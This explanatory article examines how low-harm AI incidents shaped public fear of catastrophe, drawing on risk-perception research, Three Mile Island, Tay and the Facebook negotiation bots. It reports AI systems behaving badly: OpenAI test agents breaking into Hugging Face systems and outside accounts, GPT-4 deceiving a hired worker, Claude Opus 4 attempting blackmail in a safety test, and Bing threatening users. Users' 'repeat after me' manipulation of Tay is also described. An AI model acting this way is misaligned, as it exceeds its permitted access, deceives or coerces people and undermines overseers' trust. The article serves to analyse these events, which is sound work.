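# AI incidents that did little physical harm but shaped public fear of AI

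## What counts as a low-harm incident that shaped opinion?

A low-harm AI incident is a reported event involving an AI system that caused no deaths or injuries and only limited other damage. Since 2016, a handful of these incidents have become stock examples in public debate about catastrophic risk, the chance that AI causes death or loss of human control on a very large scale, up to human extinction. Some involved chatbots that abused or threatened people, and others came from safety tests inside AI companies. People who fear a catastrophe cite them as early signs of what more capable systems might do. Sceptics reply that a small event is poor evidence of a large danger. Both sides tend to assume that the incidents changed public opinion, but this is harder to establish than it seems.

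The break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, shows how much the damage from an incident can differ from the response to it. In July 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) that OpenAI was testing got into the company's systems. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, the keys that the company's services use to identify themselves. The company found no sign of tampering with its public models. Dubach (2026) later counted five customer datasets among those the agents reached, and found that no unauthorised software change was released. OpenAI also confirmed that its models had broken into four accounts on four publicly available services (Fortune, 2026), but nobody was physically harmed.

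The response was much larger than the harm. CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI* (2026) said that a model "went rogue". The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* reported that members of Congress had expressed alarm and that the White House was following the matter, and it predicted more calls for federal oversight. By August 7, Forlini (2026) was describing a public relations problem that cost OpenAI millions in *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis*. Risk researchers use two terms for this kind of mismatch. Signal value is how much an event seems to reveal about future danger, and social amplification is the process by which media and institutions make a risk seem larger or smaller than its direct damage suggests.

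### Incidents, hazards and near misses

The most widely used definitions come from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, set them out after a review of more than 30 existing frameworks, standards and laws. An AI incident is an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to at least one of four harms:

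- (a) injury or harm to people's health;
- (b) disruption of the running of critical infrastructure;
- (c) violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, workers' rights or intellectual property;
- (d) damage to property, to communities or to the natural environment.

An AI hazard is an event that "could plausibly lead to" one of the harms that define an AI incident. Two more severe categories are the serious incident, which involves death or comparably grave harm, and the AI disaster, which disrupts a community or society so badly that it may be unable to cope using its own resources. A serious hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to either.

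This scheme covers more than bodily injury. Psychological harm counts as harm to health under (a). Financial loss and damage to an organisation's reputation count as harm to property under (d). Damage to a person's reputation falls under (c), together with hate speech and disinformation. Privacy breaches also fall under (c), because Perset and Aranda treat privacy as a fundamental right. A chatbot that posts racist abuse has therefore caused an AI incident even if nobody was in physical danger. An event that injures nobody can still do a great deal of damage, for example by exposing the medical records of millions of people, and it would be misleading to call such an event low-harm.

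A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, because of luck or a safeguard. Perset and Aranda class near misses as hazards and define them more broadly, as any AI incident that almost happened, serious or not. A low-harm event is not necessarily a near miss. Anyone with the facts can check whether an event did little harm, but calling it a near miss requires an argument about what would have happened if something had gone differently. The Hugging Face break-in was low-harm by the company's own account. Whether it was a near miss depends on what else the agents could have done, which is less well documented. Dubach points out that the absence of a shipped software change does not show that the agents lacked the access to make one.

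In practice, harm and potential harm are hard to separate. A humanoid robot at a festival in Tianjin, China, malfunctioned and went for a visitor who had put out a hand to shake. *Malfunctioning Humanoid Robot Attacks Festival Attendee*, an entry in the OECD's automated monitor of news reports, is labelled an "incident" although no one reported an injury. The stated reason, written by an AI system and not an official OECD view, is that the malfunction led to "a harm or injury risk". Under the OECD's definitions, however, a risk of injury without an injury is a hazard. Counting the bystanders' alarm as psychological harm could justify the label, but it would also make almost any frightening event an incident.

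Databases have a similar problem. The AI Incident Database, a nonprofit collection that opened in November 2020, is meant to track realised harm, but its more than 1,200 entries include near misses, according to *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists seven ways in which reporting systems differ, including how far a risk has materialised. So a rising count of "AI incidents" is weak evidence of rising harm unless one knows which events are counted.

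The cases below come up most often in the argument over catastrophic risk.

| Year | What happened | Direct damage |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Microsoft's chatbot Tay posted racist and abusive messages on Twitter | Offensive posts |
| 2017 | Two Facebook negotiation programs drifted from English into a shorthand | None |
| 2022 | A Google engineer declared the chatbot LaMDA sentient | None to the public; the engineer lost the job |
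| 2023 | Microsoft's Bing chatbot professed love to a journalist and threatened users | At most, distress to some users |
| 2023 | In a safety test, OpenAI's GPT-4 told a hired worker that it was a person with poor eyesight | One deceived worker |
| 2023 | A US Air Force colonel described a simulated drone that killed its operator; the Air Force denied running any such simulation | None |
| 2025 | In a test by the AI company Anthropic, its model Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail a fictional engineer | None |
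| 2026 | OpenAI agents under test broke into Hugging Face | Access to internal and customer datasets and to credentials |

Tay and the Hugging Face break-in are fairly clear incidents in the OECD's sense. The blackmail test is a hazard at most, and whether it qualifies depends on whether a model could "plausibly" do the same to a real person for real stakes. The definition doesn't settle that, and people who think the set-up was too artificial to mean anything will say it isn't a hazard. The drone story fits neither category because there was no event. It is in the table because people reacted to the report.

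### Warning shots, fire alarms and focusing events

People who worry about catastrophic risk use inconsistent terms for events that might alert others to it, and "warning shot" causes the most confusion. The entry *Warning shot* on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, defines it as "a global catastrophe that indirectly reduces existential risk" by making people more concerned about future catastrophes. (Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent ruin of humanity's prospects.) *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), a page by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, points out that this definition requires large-scale harm. None of the incidents in the table caused harm close to that scale.

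In much other writing on AI risk, a warning shot need not cause harm. It is any event that makes a substantial share of the people who matter, such as government officials and AI researchers, much more worried about existential risk from AI. A very good book could qualify. Writers also disagree about how large the share must be. Some want more than half of current sceptics to change their minds, while others object that even the COVID-19 pandemic would probably fail that standard as a warning shot about pandemics. In a third usage, closer to the naval image behind the phrase, a warning shot by definition harms nobody.

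The same break-in is too mild to count as a warning shot under the EA Forum's definition, might count under the definition based on concern, and is close to the standard case under the naval one. The definition based on concern includes the effect on opinion, so calling an event a warning shot in that sense before anyone has measured opinion assumes what needs to be shown. A middle definition fits low-harm incidents best, in which a warning shot is an event short of the feared disaster that makes people more concerned about that disaster or readier to act. This definition also requires an effect, so applying the label requires evidence of one.

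The EA Forum proposes the term "warning sign" for events that raise concern without being catastrophes, and AI Impacts adopts it. A "fire alarm" is more specific. AI Impacts takes that term from a 2017 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and prominent writer on the dangers of AI. In his account, a fire alarm creates "common knowledge that action is now due and socially acceptable". Common knowledge means that everyone knows something and knows that everyone else knows it. People in a room filling with smoke may each suspect a fire but stay seated for fear of looking foolish, and the alarm makes it acceptable to stand up. An incident could therefore work as a fire alarm without giving anyone new information. In the EA Forum's version, the common knowledge is about the danger rather than the need to act. Both sources note that people also use "warning shot" and "fire alarm" loosely to mean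 "warning sign".

The political scientist John Kingdon, who studied how problems reach the agenda of the US Congress, used the term "focusing events" for events that push an issue to the attention of government. Birkland (2019), in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, finds that Kingdon's term covers three different things: a crisis or disaster that "bowls over" everything else on the agenda, a symbol that suddenly catches on, and a policymaker's personal experience. Birkland would keep only the first, and defines a potential focusing event more strictly as one that is rare and harmful, affects a particular community, and comes to the notice of elites and the public at the same time.

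Low-harm AI incidents fit that definition poorly because they don't meet its requirement of harm. They look more like Kingdon's symbols. Kingdon's example was the CAT scanner, which came to stand for the rising cost of American medicine because it captured a problem people already vaguely sensed. On this model, a symbol reinforces an existing worry rather than creating one. If that holds for AI, incidents should confirm existing fears more often than they change minds. Birkland adds that large events also become symbols over time, and that the parties to a debate then give them whatever meaning suits their goals.

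### Four meanings of "shaped public perception"

Saying that an incident shaped public perception can mean that many people heard of it, that attitudes changed, that the issue became more salient (people ranked it higher among their concerns), or that institutions acted. Writers often treat evidence for one of these as evidence for another.

News volume and search traffic give a rough measure of reach, meaning whether people heard of an event. A survey that names the event and asks whether people recall it gives a better one. General awareness of AI is not a substitute. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked US adults how much they had heard about AI, in one survey in February and March 2026 and another from June 16 to July 19. The results are useful for tracking attention to AI, but they can hardly measure attention to the Hugging Face break-in, which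 the company disclosed three days before the second survey closed.

Measuring whether an incident changed attitudes requires asking comparable samples the same question before and after it. In September 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were concerned about a potential AI threat to human survival, but without an earlier result for the same question, the poll cannot show that any incident produced the concern.

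Pew Research Center (2026) has repeatedly asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The share who were more concerned was 37% in November 2021 (when the wording was slightly different) and 38% in December 2022. It rose to 52% by early August 2023 and has stayed between 50% and 52% in the three surveys since then, the latest in June 2026. The 14-point jump came in the months when the Bing chatbot was making headlines, but ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released at the end of November 2022, was also reaching a mass public in those months, so the surveys can't be used to separate their effects. That would require surveys only days apart on either side of an event, or an experiment that shows an account of the incident to some people and not to others.

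The survey question must also match the fear being studied. Pew asks about concern in general, which might be about work or privacy rather than catastrophe. Between August 2024 and June 2026, the share of Americans who expected AI to mean fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% to 71%, while general concern changed by one point. Worries about AI can evidently change separately, so a change in one doesn't reliably indicate a change in another.

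Salience differs from belief, because people can believe in a danger and give it little thought. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported on a poll of 3,008 registered US voters from late May and early June 2026. In the poll, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, and 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of all voters, or about nine in ten of those who expected extinction, thought it likely but did not name AI as a top issue. An incident could matter a good deal in politics without changing the 27%, if it led some of those people to rank AI near the top of their list. Only repeatedly asking people to rank issues against one another would detect that change.

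Institutional actions, such as laws, hearings and company rules, are the easiest effects to document, but they don't always reflect a shift in public opinion. After the break-in, OpenAI said it was tightening its models' access to the internet and isolating its test environments more strictly, the Washington Examiner reported, and it could do that without any such shift. It is also hard to work out what would have happened anyway. AI Impacts' history of warning signs includes the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The harm was "too small to measure", and no new plant began construction in the United States for decades afterwards. But AI Impacts also notes that safety regulation was already tightening and that utilities had already cancelled many planned plants, so the accident reinforced an existing trend.

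A claim that an incident influenced institutions therefore needs evidence of the trend beforehand and some sign that the people who acted did so because of the incident. Birkland also stresses that a focusing event doesn't guarantee policy change, and that nobody can tell how much an event focused attention until its effects have played out. Birkland's own work looked at the two years after an event, which for the Hugging Face break-in would run to July 2028.

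## Why can an event that hurts nobody raise fear of catastrophe?

People judge a technology both by the damage it has done and by what each event suggests might happen next, and a small event can seem very informative. Psychologists and risk researchers developed this idea from the 1970s to the 1990s, mainly by studying nuclear power and toxic chemicals. *A systematic literature review on risk perception of Artificial Narrow Intelligence* (2025) found many studies of what people think about AI's risks but little systematic work on how they form those views. Explanations of how AI incidents cause fear therefore rest mostly on analogy with older technologies.

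### Dread and unknown risk

The psychologist Paul Slovic summarised a decade of studies in *Perception of Risk*, a 1987 article in *Science*. In one study, 40 members of the League of Women Voters, 30 college students, 25 members of a business and community service club, and 15 professional risk assessors ranked 30 activities and technologies by risk. The League members and the students ranked nuclear power first, while the risk assessors ranked it 20th. But the assessors considered X-rays riskier than the League members did, ranking them 7th rather than 22nd.

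The League members and students gave nuclear power the lowest estimate of deaths in an average year of anything on the list and still called it the riskiest, so wrong beliefs about death rates don't explain the gap. They rated it that way partly because they thought a disastrous year could be far worse than an average one, and the rest of the reason seemed to be the kind of risk it was. All four groups rated the 30 items on nine qualities, such as whether people take on the risk voluntarily and whether they can control it. Their answers were similar, and nuclear power came out at or near the bad end of every scale. So the experts agreed that people dreaded nuclear power and had little control over it, but they didn't count that as risk, and their rankings followed expected annual deaths.

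Many of these qualities go together. In a larger study of 81 hazards and 18 qualities, Slovic and colleagues used factor analysis, a statistical method that replaces many correlated ratings with a few underlying scales. The two most important scales were "dread risk" and "unknown risk". Dread risk combines lack of control, a feeling of dread, catastrophic potential, fatal consequences and an unfair division of risks and benefits. Nuclear weapons and nuclear power scored highest on it. Unknown risk combines being new, invisible, poorly understood and slow to show harm, and genetic engineering scored very high on it. Dread risk predicted public opinion much better than unknown risk did. The more dread a hazard evoked, the riskier people thought it was and the more strictly they wanted government to regulate it.

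Slovic also measured each hazard's signal value, the degree to which people thought an accident would warn society that similar or worse accidents were likely. Signal value was highest for hazards that scored high on both dread and unknown risk. A train wreck can kill many people and cause little alarm beyond the victims' families and friends, because people think they already understand trains. But a small accident at a reactor or a genetics laboratory can cause great alarm if people take it to mean that nobody understands or controls the technology.

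A new failure changes the estimated failure rate of an unfamiliar system more than that of a familiar one. If a system has failed 1,000 times in a million uses, one more failure raises the estimate by about a tenth of one percent. If it has failed once in 20 uses, a failure on the next use nearly doubles the estimate. It is harder to judge whether a small AI failure is good evidence about a very large one, because the two may have different causes. Slovic concluded that preventing a high-signal accident may be worth more money than its direct damage alone would justify.

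### Where AI falls on the two scales

In April 2025, Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues had 300 Italian workers, about half of them in IT, rate seven digital hazards on scales from 1 to 7 (*Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Generative AI scored highest on unknown risk, with an average of 4.50, followed by sharing information on social media at 3.56. On dread, AI scored 4.39, above the middle of the scale but below malware, identity theft and the theft of login details. Carbone and colleagues place generative AI in the high-dread, high-unknown quadrant, where Slovic's work would predict high signal value.

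The same workers rated generative AI as the second least risky of the seven hazards, ahead of only web browsing. People who dreaded it more also thought it riskier (a correlation of 0.47), but finding it unfamiliar made almost no difference (−0.05). If that holds more widely, an incident that makes AI look strange should raise less fear than one that makes it look deadly or uncontrollable. But the study described AI to participants as software that produces text, images and video, like ChatGPT. They might have rated an autonomous agent with access to other people's computers quite differently.

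There is also some doubt about whether two scales are enough. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024), in *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, collected ratings of 1,004 sources of risk, including AI, on nine of the traditional qualities. Together, these explained about 82% of the variation in how risky people thought things were, so Slovic's general approach held up well. But a single scale, which combined dread with some of the newness and unfamiliarity that Slovic had placed on the other scale, accounted for most of what the qualities explained. The second scale explained barely more than the third, fourth or fifth.

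*Public health crisis as a stress test* found another departure from the two-scale pattern in American views of COVID-19, mpox and the vaccines against them. For half of these, lack of control and involuntary exposure formed a third factor, separate from dread. This could matter for AI, since loss of control is a large part of what people who expect a catastrophe fear. Nobody seems to have tested whether views of AI show the same split.

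There is some evidence that fear of AI doesn't fade as people get used to it, as it should if AI were frightening mainly because it is new. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* compared American views in 2024 and 2025 and found no improvement, even though more people were using AI. The strongest concern was about unintended consequences. The evidence is limited, because a year is a short time and the questions were about AI science and scientists rather than catastrophe.

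### From an event to its ripples

Most people never experience a reactor accident or a misbehaving AI agent, but hear about it from someone else. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn, Slovic and colleagues, 1988) set out a framework for what happens as news of an event spreads, to explain why events that technical experts consider minor sometimes produce strong public concern and large economic effects. Roger Kasperson, the lead author, later wrote in *The social amplification of risk and low-level radiation* (2012) that this was especially true of exposure to low levels of radiation.

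The process has five steps.

1. An event gives off signals, meaning pieces of information about a risk. The event may be an accident, but it may also be the discovery of a problem or a report about one.
2. Relays, which the framework calls "amplification stations", pick up the signals and pass them on. They include the scientists who assess the risk, the agency in charge of it, the news media, activists, and people's friends and colleagues. Each relay leaves out part of the message, stresses other parts and adds its own interpretation.
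3. People respond. They use mental shortcuts, apply their values, look to their own social group, and ask what the event portends. They may also start to avoid a place or product that now has a bad name.
4. Their responses have secondary effects, such as lost sales, higher insurance costs, protests, new regulation and distrust of other technologies.
5. Other people notice the secondary effects and respond to those, so the consequences spread further from the original event.

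A cheese recall shows how large the effect of the last two steps can be. Switzerland recalled and burned 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or because of bacterial contamination. French producers of the same cheese were pleased at first, but then worldwide consumption fell by more than 25% for every producer, including those whose cheese was fine.

The relays can also make a risk seem smaller. Kasperson and colleagues name indoor radon, smoking and driving without a seat belt as serious hazards that people took too calmly. Scientists and regulators are relays too, and they can change the message before journalists see it. In 1984 the US Environmental Protection Agency knew that leaded petrol was releasing ethylene dibromide, a pesticide also used as a fuel additive, into the air. The public was anxious about contaminated food and water, and the agency concentrated on those. As a result, people heard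 about the cancer risk from food and water but not from the air.

Four features of the information matter most in this account: how much of it there is, whether experts dispute it, how dramatic it is, and what symbols it calls to mind. Balanced coverage may not reduce fear much. Kasperson and colleagues doubt that reassuring statements can cancel out frightening ones, and cite physicist Alvin Weinberg's remark that it is much harder to "unscare" people than to scare them.

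Their list of five events that could have high signal value includes no accident that injures someone. One event is an official resigning on grounds of conscience, which may suggest that managers are hiding something. Another is a dispute among scientists over a study, which may suggest that experts don't understand the hazard. Even a regulator's statement that a risk is very low can alarm people if they take it to mean that the regulator doesn't care about them. On this account, a laboratory result or an employee's public warning about AI can raise fear without an accident.

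Laboratory experiments support the claim about relays. Jagiello and Hills (2018) gave people balanced information and had them pass it along a chain by writing a message for the next person. The further a message travelled, the more negative statements it contained, and the effect was strongest for a topic that people dreaded. Showing participants the original information again did not correct the drift. The chains were short and made up of strangers, with no newspapers or officials involved, so the experiments test only one part of the framework.

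### Easy recall and spreading belief

The mental shortcut researchers mention most often here is the availability heuristic, in which people judge how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described it in *Availability* (1973). In one experiment, participants heard a list of 39 names. On some lists the 19 women were famous and the 20 men less so, and on others it was the reverse. Of the 99 people who then compared the numbers of men and women, 80 wrongly thought there were more of the sex with the famous names, because those names were easier to remember.

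An AI catastrophe is an odd case for this heuristic because nobody can remember one. An incident can at most make a catastrophe easier to imagine. Kasperson and colleagues say that dramatic accidents have this effect, as well as making a hazard easier to remember. But films and novels about dangerous machines also help people imagine a catastrophe, and did so long before Tay. Someone who can already vividly imagine an AI disaster may not need an incident to bring it to mind.

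*Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), by the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, uses the availability heuristic to explain how beliefs spread. It describes a loop in which talk about a danger makes examples easier to recall, the danger then seems more plausible, and more people talk about it. The loop continues partly because some people know little about the danger and reasonably take other people's concern as evidence, and partly because others have doubts but keep quiet to avoid looking callous or foolish. Kuran and Sunstein also describe "availability entrepreneurs", activists or officials who understand the process and publicise particular cases to start it. One of their main examples is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State built beside a chemical waste dump, where they argue that public alarm went well beyond the evidence of harm to health.

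These ideas overlap, but they predict different reactions to an AI incident. If Slovic is right, the technology matters most, and people should fear a mishap less when it involves a familiar system than when it involves a strange one. If the fear comes from easy recall, it should be stronger after a vivid incident and weaken as memories fade. In a cascade, fear depends on what other people are saying. If people are hiding their doubts, they should sound less worried in an anonymous survey than in public, and the fear could collapse quickly once a few doubters speak up. The amplification framework is the broadest of the four. It can include the other three, and it adds institutions, money and law, which can prolong an event's effects after individual fear has faded.

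### Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, a cooling failure at Three Mile Island melted about half of one reactor's core. A valve had stuck open, and the operators misread the problem and made it worse.

The Three Mile Island accident exposed the public to little radiation. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimates that the roughly two million people in the area received an average of about 1 millirem each, compared with about 6 from a chest X-ray and 100 to 125 a year from local natural sources. A person who stood at the edge of the site for the whole accident would have received less than 100. The presidential commission that investigated the accident concluded in October 1979 that it would cause either no cancers or too few to detect, and that its main effect on health was mental distress. Later research mostly supports this. A University of Pittsburgh study followed about 32,000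 nearby residents until 1998 and found no consistent evidence that the radiation had affected deaths overall. But the epidemiologist Steve Wing and colleagues argued in 1997 that cancer rates had been higher where the plume of radioactive gas passed, and that the official dose estimates might be too low.

The accident did, however, destroy a nearly new reactor, and the clean-up took more than a decade and cost about $1 billion. The accident shows what can happen when nobody is physically hurt, but it was much more damaging than a chatbot's threats.

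Official advice and reports about the reactor made the danger seem greater than it was. Two days into the accident, Pennsylvania's governor advised pregnant women and young children within five miles to leave. About 140,000 people left, far more than the advice covered. Then came the most frightening signal, reports that a hydrogen bubble inside the reactor might explode. Kasperson and colleagues give these reports as an example of dramatisation. The presidential commission found that this was groundless. The fear had come from a mistake by experts at the NRC, and the commission criticised the agency for making no effort to tell the public it had been wrong.

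In polls by CBS News and the New York Times, the share of Americans who approved of building more nuclear plants fell from 69% in July 1977 to 46% in April 1979, shortly after the Three Mile Island accident. That drop may have had other causes too, because the polls were 21 months apart and *The China Syndrome*, a popular film about a cover-up at a nuclear plant, had opened 12 days before the accident. The question was also about building plants, which people can oppose because of cost or distrust without expecting a catastrophe.

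Three Mile Island's effect on regulation is easier to trace. The NRC required better operator training, changes to control rooms and much more detailed emergency planning. One result was the end of Shoreham, a plant on Long Island that cost about $6 billion. The new rules required a workable plan for protecting people within about 10 miles of a plant. In 1983, Suffolk County decided that Long Island could not be evacuated safely and refused to take part in a plan. The plant was finished but never went into commercial operation. Chernobyl had hardened opposition by the time the owner gave up in 1989, but the county's leverage came from the planning requirement that Three Mile Island had prompted.

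Some secondary effects may have increased the physical danger. Kasperson and colleagues report that after the accident, operators around the world shut down and restarted reactors more often for safety checks, although shutdown and restart are by far the riskiest phases of running a reactor.

Reactor orders in the United States had already collapsed before the accident, although people often blame it for that too. According to the US Energy Information Administration, utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973, four in 1975 and two in 1978. Demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had expected, while construction costs and interest rates were rising. The accident led to new rules that made plants under construction more expensive, and it could have prevented a recovery in orders, but it's hard to say how many reactors utilities would have ordered in the 1980s without it.

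### When a near miss reassures people

A lucky escape can also make people less careful. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested this in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008). Participants read about an unmanned space mission and judged its manager's decisions. The decisions were the same in every version, but the mission succeeded, failed, or escaped failure only through luck. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and well above the one whose mission failed. In a second experiment, participants had to decide whether to drive a Mars rover through dangerous weather. Those who knew that earlier drives in such conditions had ended without damage were more willing to take the risk, even though they had no better reason to think it safe.

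Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin then studied when a near miss has the opposite effect. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (2012) used scenarios about hurricanes, cruises in hurricane season and deep-water oil drilling. When people saw a near miss as a disaster that did not happen, they underestimated the danger next time and took fewer precautions. When the description emphasized how close the disaster had come, people saw it as one that almost happened, and the effect disappeared or reversed. The pattern held across different levels of experience with the hazards.

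An incident in which an AI system misbehaves and nothing bad follows could just as well teach people that misbehaving AI is harmless as make them more afraid. A series of such incidents might teach this more effectively, as a run of storms that miss a town can make its residents less likely to evacuate. In some cases the calmer reaction would be correct. If a safeguard stopped the damage, the incident is some evidence that the safeguard works. The experiments, however, concern escapes by luck, where the good outcome is little evidence of safety.

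It isn't clear how well these results carry over to AI. Hurricanes are familiar, and the participants were mostly deciding what to do about a risk to themselves or to a project, whereas people who hear about an AI incident are reading about a distant company's software or forming an opinion about human extinction. Slovic's work suggests that near misses should be more alarming in an unfamiliar technology, but these experiments didn't compare familiar and unfamiliar technologies.

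### Disputes over the amplification framework

When the framework appeared in 1988, the anthropologist Steve Rayner criticized the word "amplification" for suggesting that a true signal exists and that society distorts it. If the true risk is whatever engineers calculate, any additional public concern looks like noise. Arie Rip, who studied science and technology policy, worried the same year that researchers would apply the framework only to risks that someone had already judged exaggerated.

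Kasperson and colleagues tried to answer this objection in advance. They write that there is no such thing as "true" and "distorted" risk, and that the technical idea of risk is too narrow because it leaves out fairness, trust and indirect costs. In their view, amplification can be a correction that lets society consider things a count of deaths would miss. This reply is reasonable but only partly works, because they set out to explain why events that are minor "as assessed by technical experts" cause so much concern. In practice, they still use the experts' assessment as the standard.

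It isn't obvious how to judge whether fear of AI is proportionate to the risk. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) found that academic AI experts see less risk in AI than the public does, which resembles the old split over nuclear power. But some of the field's most prominent researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, have warned of human extinction, and there is no record of past AI catastrophes to settle the matter. So although the reaction to the Hugging Face break-in was far larger than the direct damage, that doesn't mean anyone overreacted.

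Other critics object to treating the public as an audience that receives signals. Graham Murdock, Judith Petts and Tom Horlick-Jones argued in 2003 that companies, campaigners, officials and journalists compete over what an event means, and that audiences interpret what they see and often resist it. The 1988 framework partly allows for this, since it described the news media as a battleground and treated every recipient as a relay, but it gives much less attention to who has the power to win that competition.

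A more serious complaint is that the framework can be made to fit any outcome. Its users can say that the relays amplified a small event if it causes an outcry and attenuated it if it doesn't. Kasperson and colleagues admitted that they had no finished theory and that the framework might never predict particular reactions. Defenders answer that parts of it are testable. In 1992, Ortwin Renn, one of the original authors, and others compared 128 hazard events in the United States and found that public reaction depended more on how many people were exposed to the hazard than on how many were injured or killed. That would help explain why a fault in a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users gets attention when nobody has been hurt.

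Still, the usual examples are events already known for causing an outcry. Most entries in the AI Incident Database never became famous. A theory of why Tay became famous should also explain why hundreds of other failures in an equally unfamiliar technology were forgotten. Nobody has yet compared the famous AI incidents with the forgotten ones in this way.

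## What did the chatbot scandals of 2016 to 2023 leave behind?

Between 2016 and 2023, four chatbot stories became standard examples of AI going wrong, although the programs only produced text. Each story raised a different fear. After Microsoft's Tay, people worried that users could corrupt an AI system. The Facebook negotiation bots raised the idea that machines might communicate in secret, Google's LaMDA that a machine might have a mind, and Microsoft's Bing chatbot that a machine might mean people harm. Bing contributed most to fear of catastrophe. The Facebook story also contributed, though it was largely false. Tay mainly embarrassed Microsoft, and LaMDA started an argument more about consciousness than about danger.

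### Tay

Microsoft released Tay on Twitter on March 23, 2016. The chatbot imitated a 19-year-old American woman and adjusted what it wrote based on its conversations. Microsoft had some reason to expect success, because its similar Chinese chatbot, Xiaoice, had held more than 40 million conversations since late 2014, apparently without a major incident. But some Twitter users set out to make Tay offensive, and it was soon posting racist, sexist and antisemitic messages. Microsoft took it offline after 16 hours and more than 96,000 tweets.

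Many of the worst tweets came from users who told Tay to "repeat after me" and then typed something vile. Those tweets are evidence about the users and Microsoft's precautions, but hardly about AI. Other tweets are harder to dismiss as evidence about AI, such as Tay's reply of "It was made up" when someone asked whether the Holocaust had happened.

Microsoft apologised in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (March 25, 2016) and blamed a coordinated attack by a small group of users. Five days later it accidentally put Tay back online during testing. The chatbot tweeted about drugs and then got stuck, posting "You are too fast, please take a rest" several times a second to more than 200,000 followers.

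Headlines about Tay were more mocking than cautionary. Ingram (2016), in *Microsoft's Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile*, described a novelty that "turned into a racist", and the *Daily Telegraph* called Tay "Hitler-loving", though Madhumita Murgia, also in the *Telegraph*, described it as AI at its worst and "only the beginning". Tay had no goal to pursue and no access to anything except a Twitter account, so it was a poor model for a machine that escapes human control. It was more useful as a warning about releasing a system that learns from strangers.

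People have since mostly treated Tay as a lesson. A year later, Harvard's *TayTweets with Trolls* presented it as a business case about relying on the public for training data. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said Tay had greatly influenced the company's approach to AI, and in 2019 Diana Kelley, one of its security executives, was still describing what her colleagues had learned from it. The lesson was not easy to apply. Tay's successor, Zo, came out in December 2016 and told a BuzzFeed News reporter that the Quran was violent. Meyer (2022) reported in *‘It is painful to see some of these offensive responses’* that Meta was defending its own chatbot, BlenderBot 3, over antisemitic replies in August 2022.

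### The Facebook negotiation bots

The Facebook story began with a bargaining exercise. In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues trained programs to divide a few books, hats and balls by exchanging messages. Each program had private values for the items, worth 10 points in total, and both scored zero if they failed to agree. The programs first learned to imitate people by training on 5,808 human negotiations. They then practised against another program, using reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a higher score.

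The programs were scored on the deals they reached, not on the quality of their English. When both learned at the same time, their messages drifted into a kind of shorthand. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, later explained that a program might repeat "the" five times to ask for five copies of an item. To counter this, the team let only one program learn and gave it a round of practice at imitating people after every four rounds of reinforcement learning. *Deal or No Deal?* describes the problem and the fix in a few sentences.

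All of this was public by mid-June 2017, about six weeks before newspapers reported that Facebook had shut the system down. Facebook announced the work in a June 14 blog post, which mentioned that the agents had "developed their own language for negotiating". An early report, TheWrap's *Facebook Project’s Artificial Intelligence Rivals Human Dealmakers*, turned this into a claim that the researchers "had to pause the experiment".

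Newslaundry's *How the story of Facebook “shutting” its AI* (2017) traced how the story spread. On July 14 the design site Co.Design published a piece asking whether people should stop AI from inventing languages, and quoted dialogue in which one bot wrote "Balls have zero to me to me to me". The next day Elon Musk told US governors that AI was a fundamental risk to the existence of civilisation. Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called such talk irresponsible on July 24, and Musk replied that Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject was limited. The website Inquisitr wrote about the bots on July 29, Tech Times followed on July 30, and an Indian news agency passed the Tech Times version on to much of the Indian press. The agency also wrongly reported that the experiment took place days after the quarrel between Musk and Zuckerberg.

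*No, Facebook Did Not Panic and Shut Down an AI Program* (McKay, 2017) collected some of the headlines about Facebook's bots. One read "Facebook engineers panic, pull plug on AI after bots develop their own language", and another asked whether humans had just created Frankenstein. A British tabloid quoted a robotics professor who thought similar technology "could be lethal" in military robots. The *Sun* illustrated its story with scary-looking androids, according to *The ‘creepy Facebook AI’ story that captivated the media* (Citi 97.3 FM, 2017), a copy of a BBC article.

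Batra called the coverage "clickbaity and irresponsible" on July 31. Mike Lewis, who led the work, told Snopes, a fact-checking site, that "there was no panic, and the project hasn't been shut down". But he also said that "we stopped those experiments", meaning the ones in which the bots had drifted from English. When asked whether Facebook had briefly shut the bots down to reprogram them, the Co.Design reporter answered, "I mean, probably?" The newspapers were therefore wrong mainly about why the bots were shut down. Researchers stop programs all the time, and this team did so because it wanted bots that could talk to people.

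The corrections also had mistakes. McKay repeated a claim from Co.Design that the bots were a "generative adversarial network", which is a different technique from the one they used.
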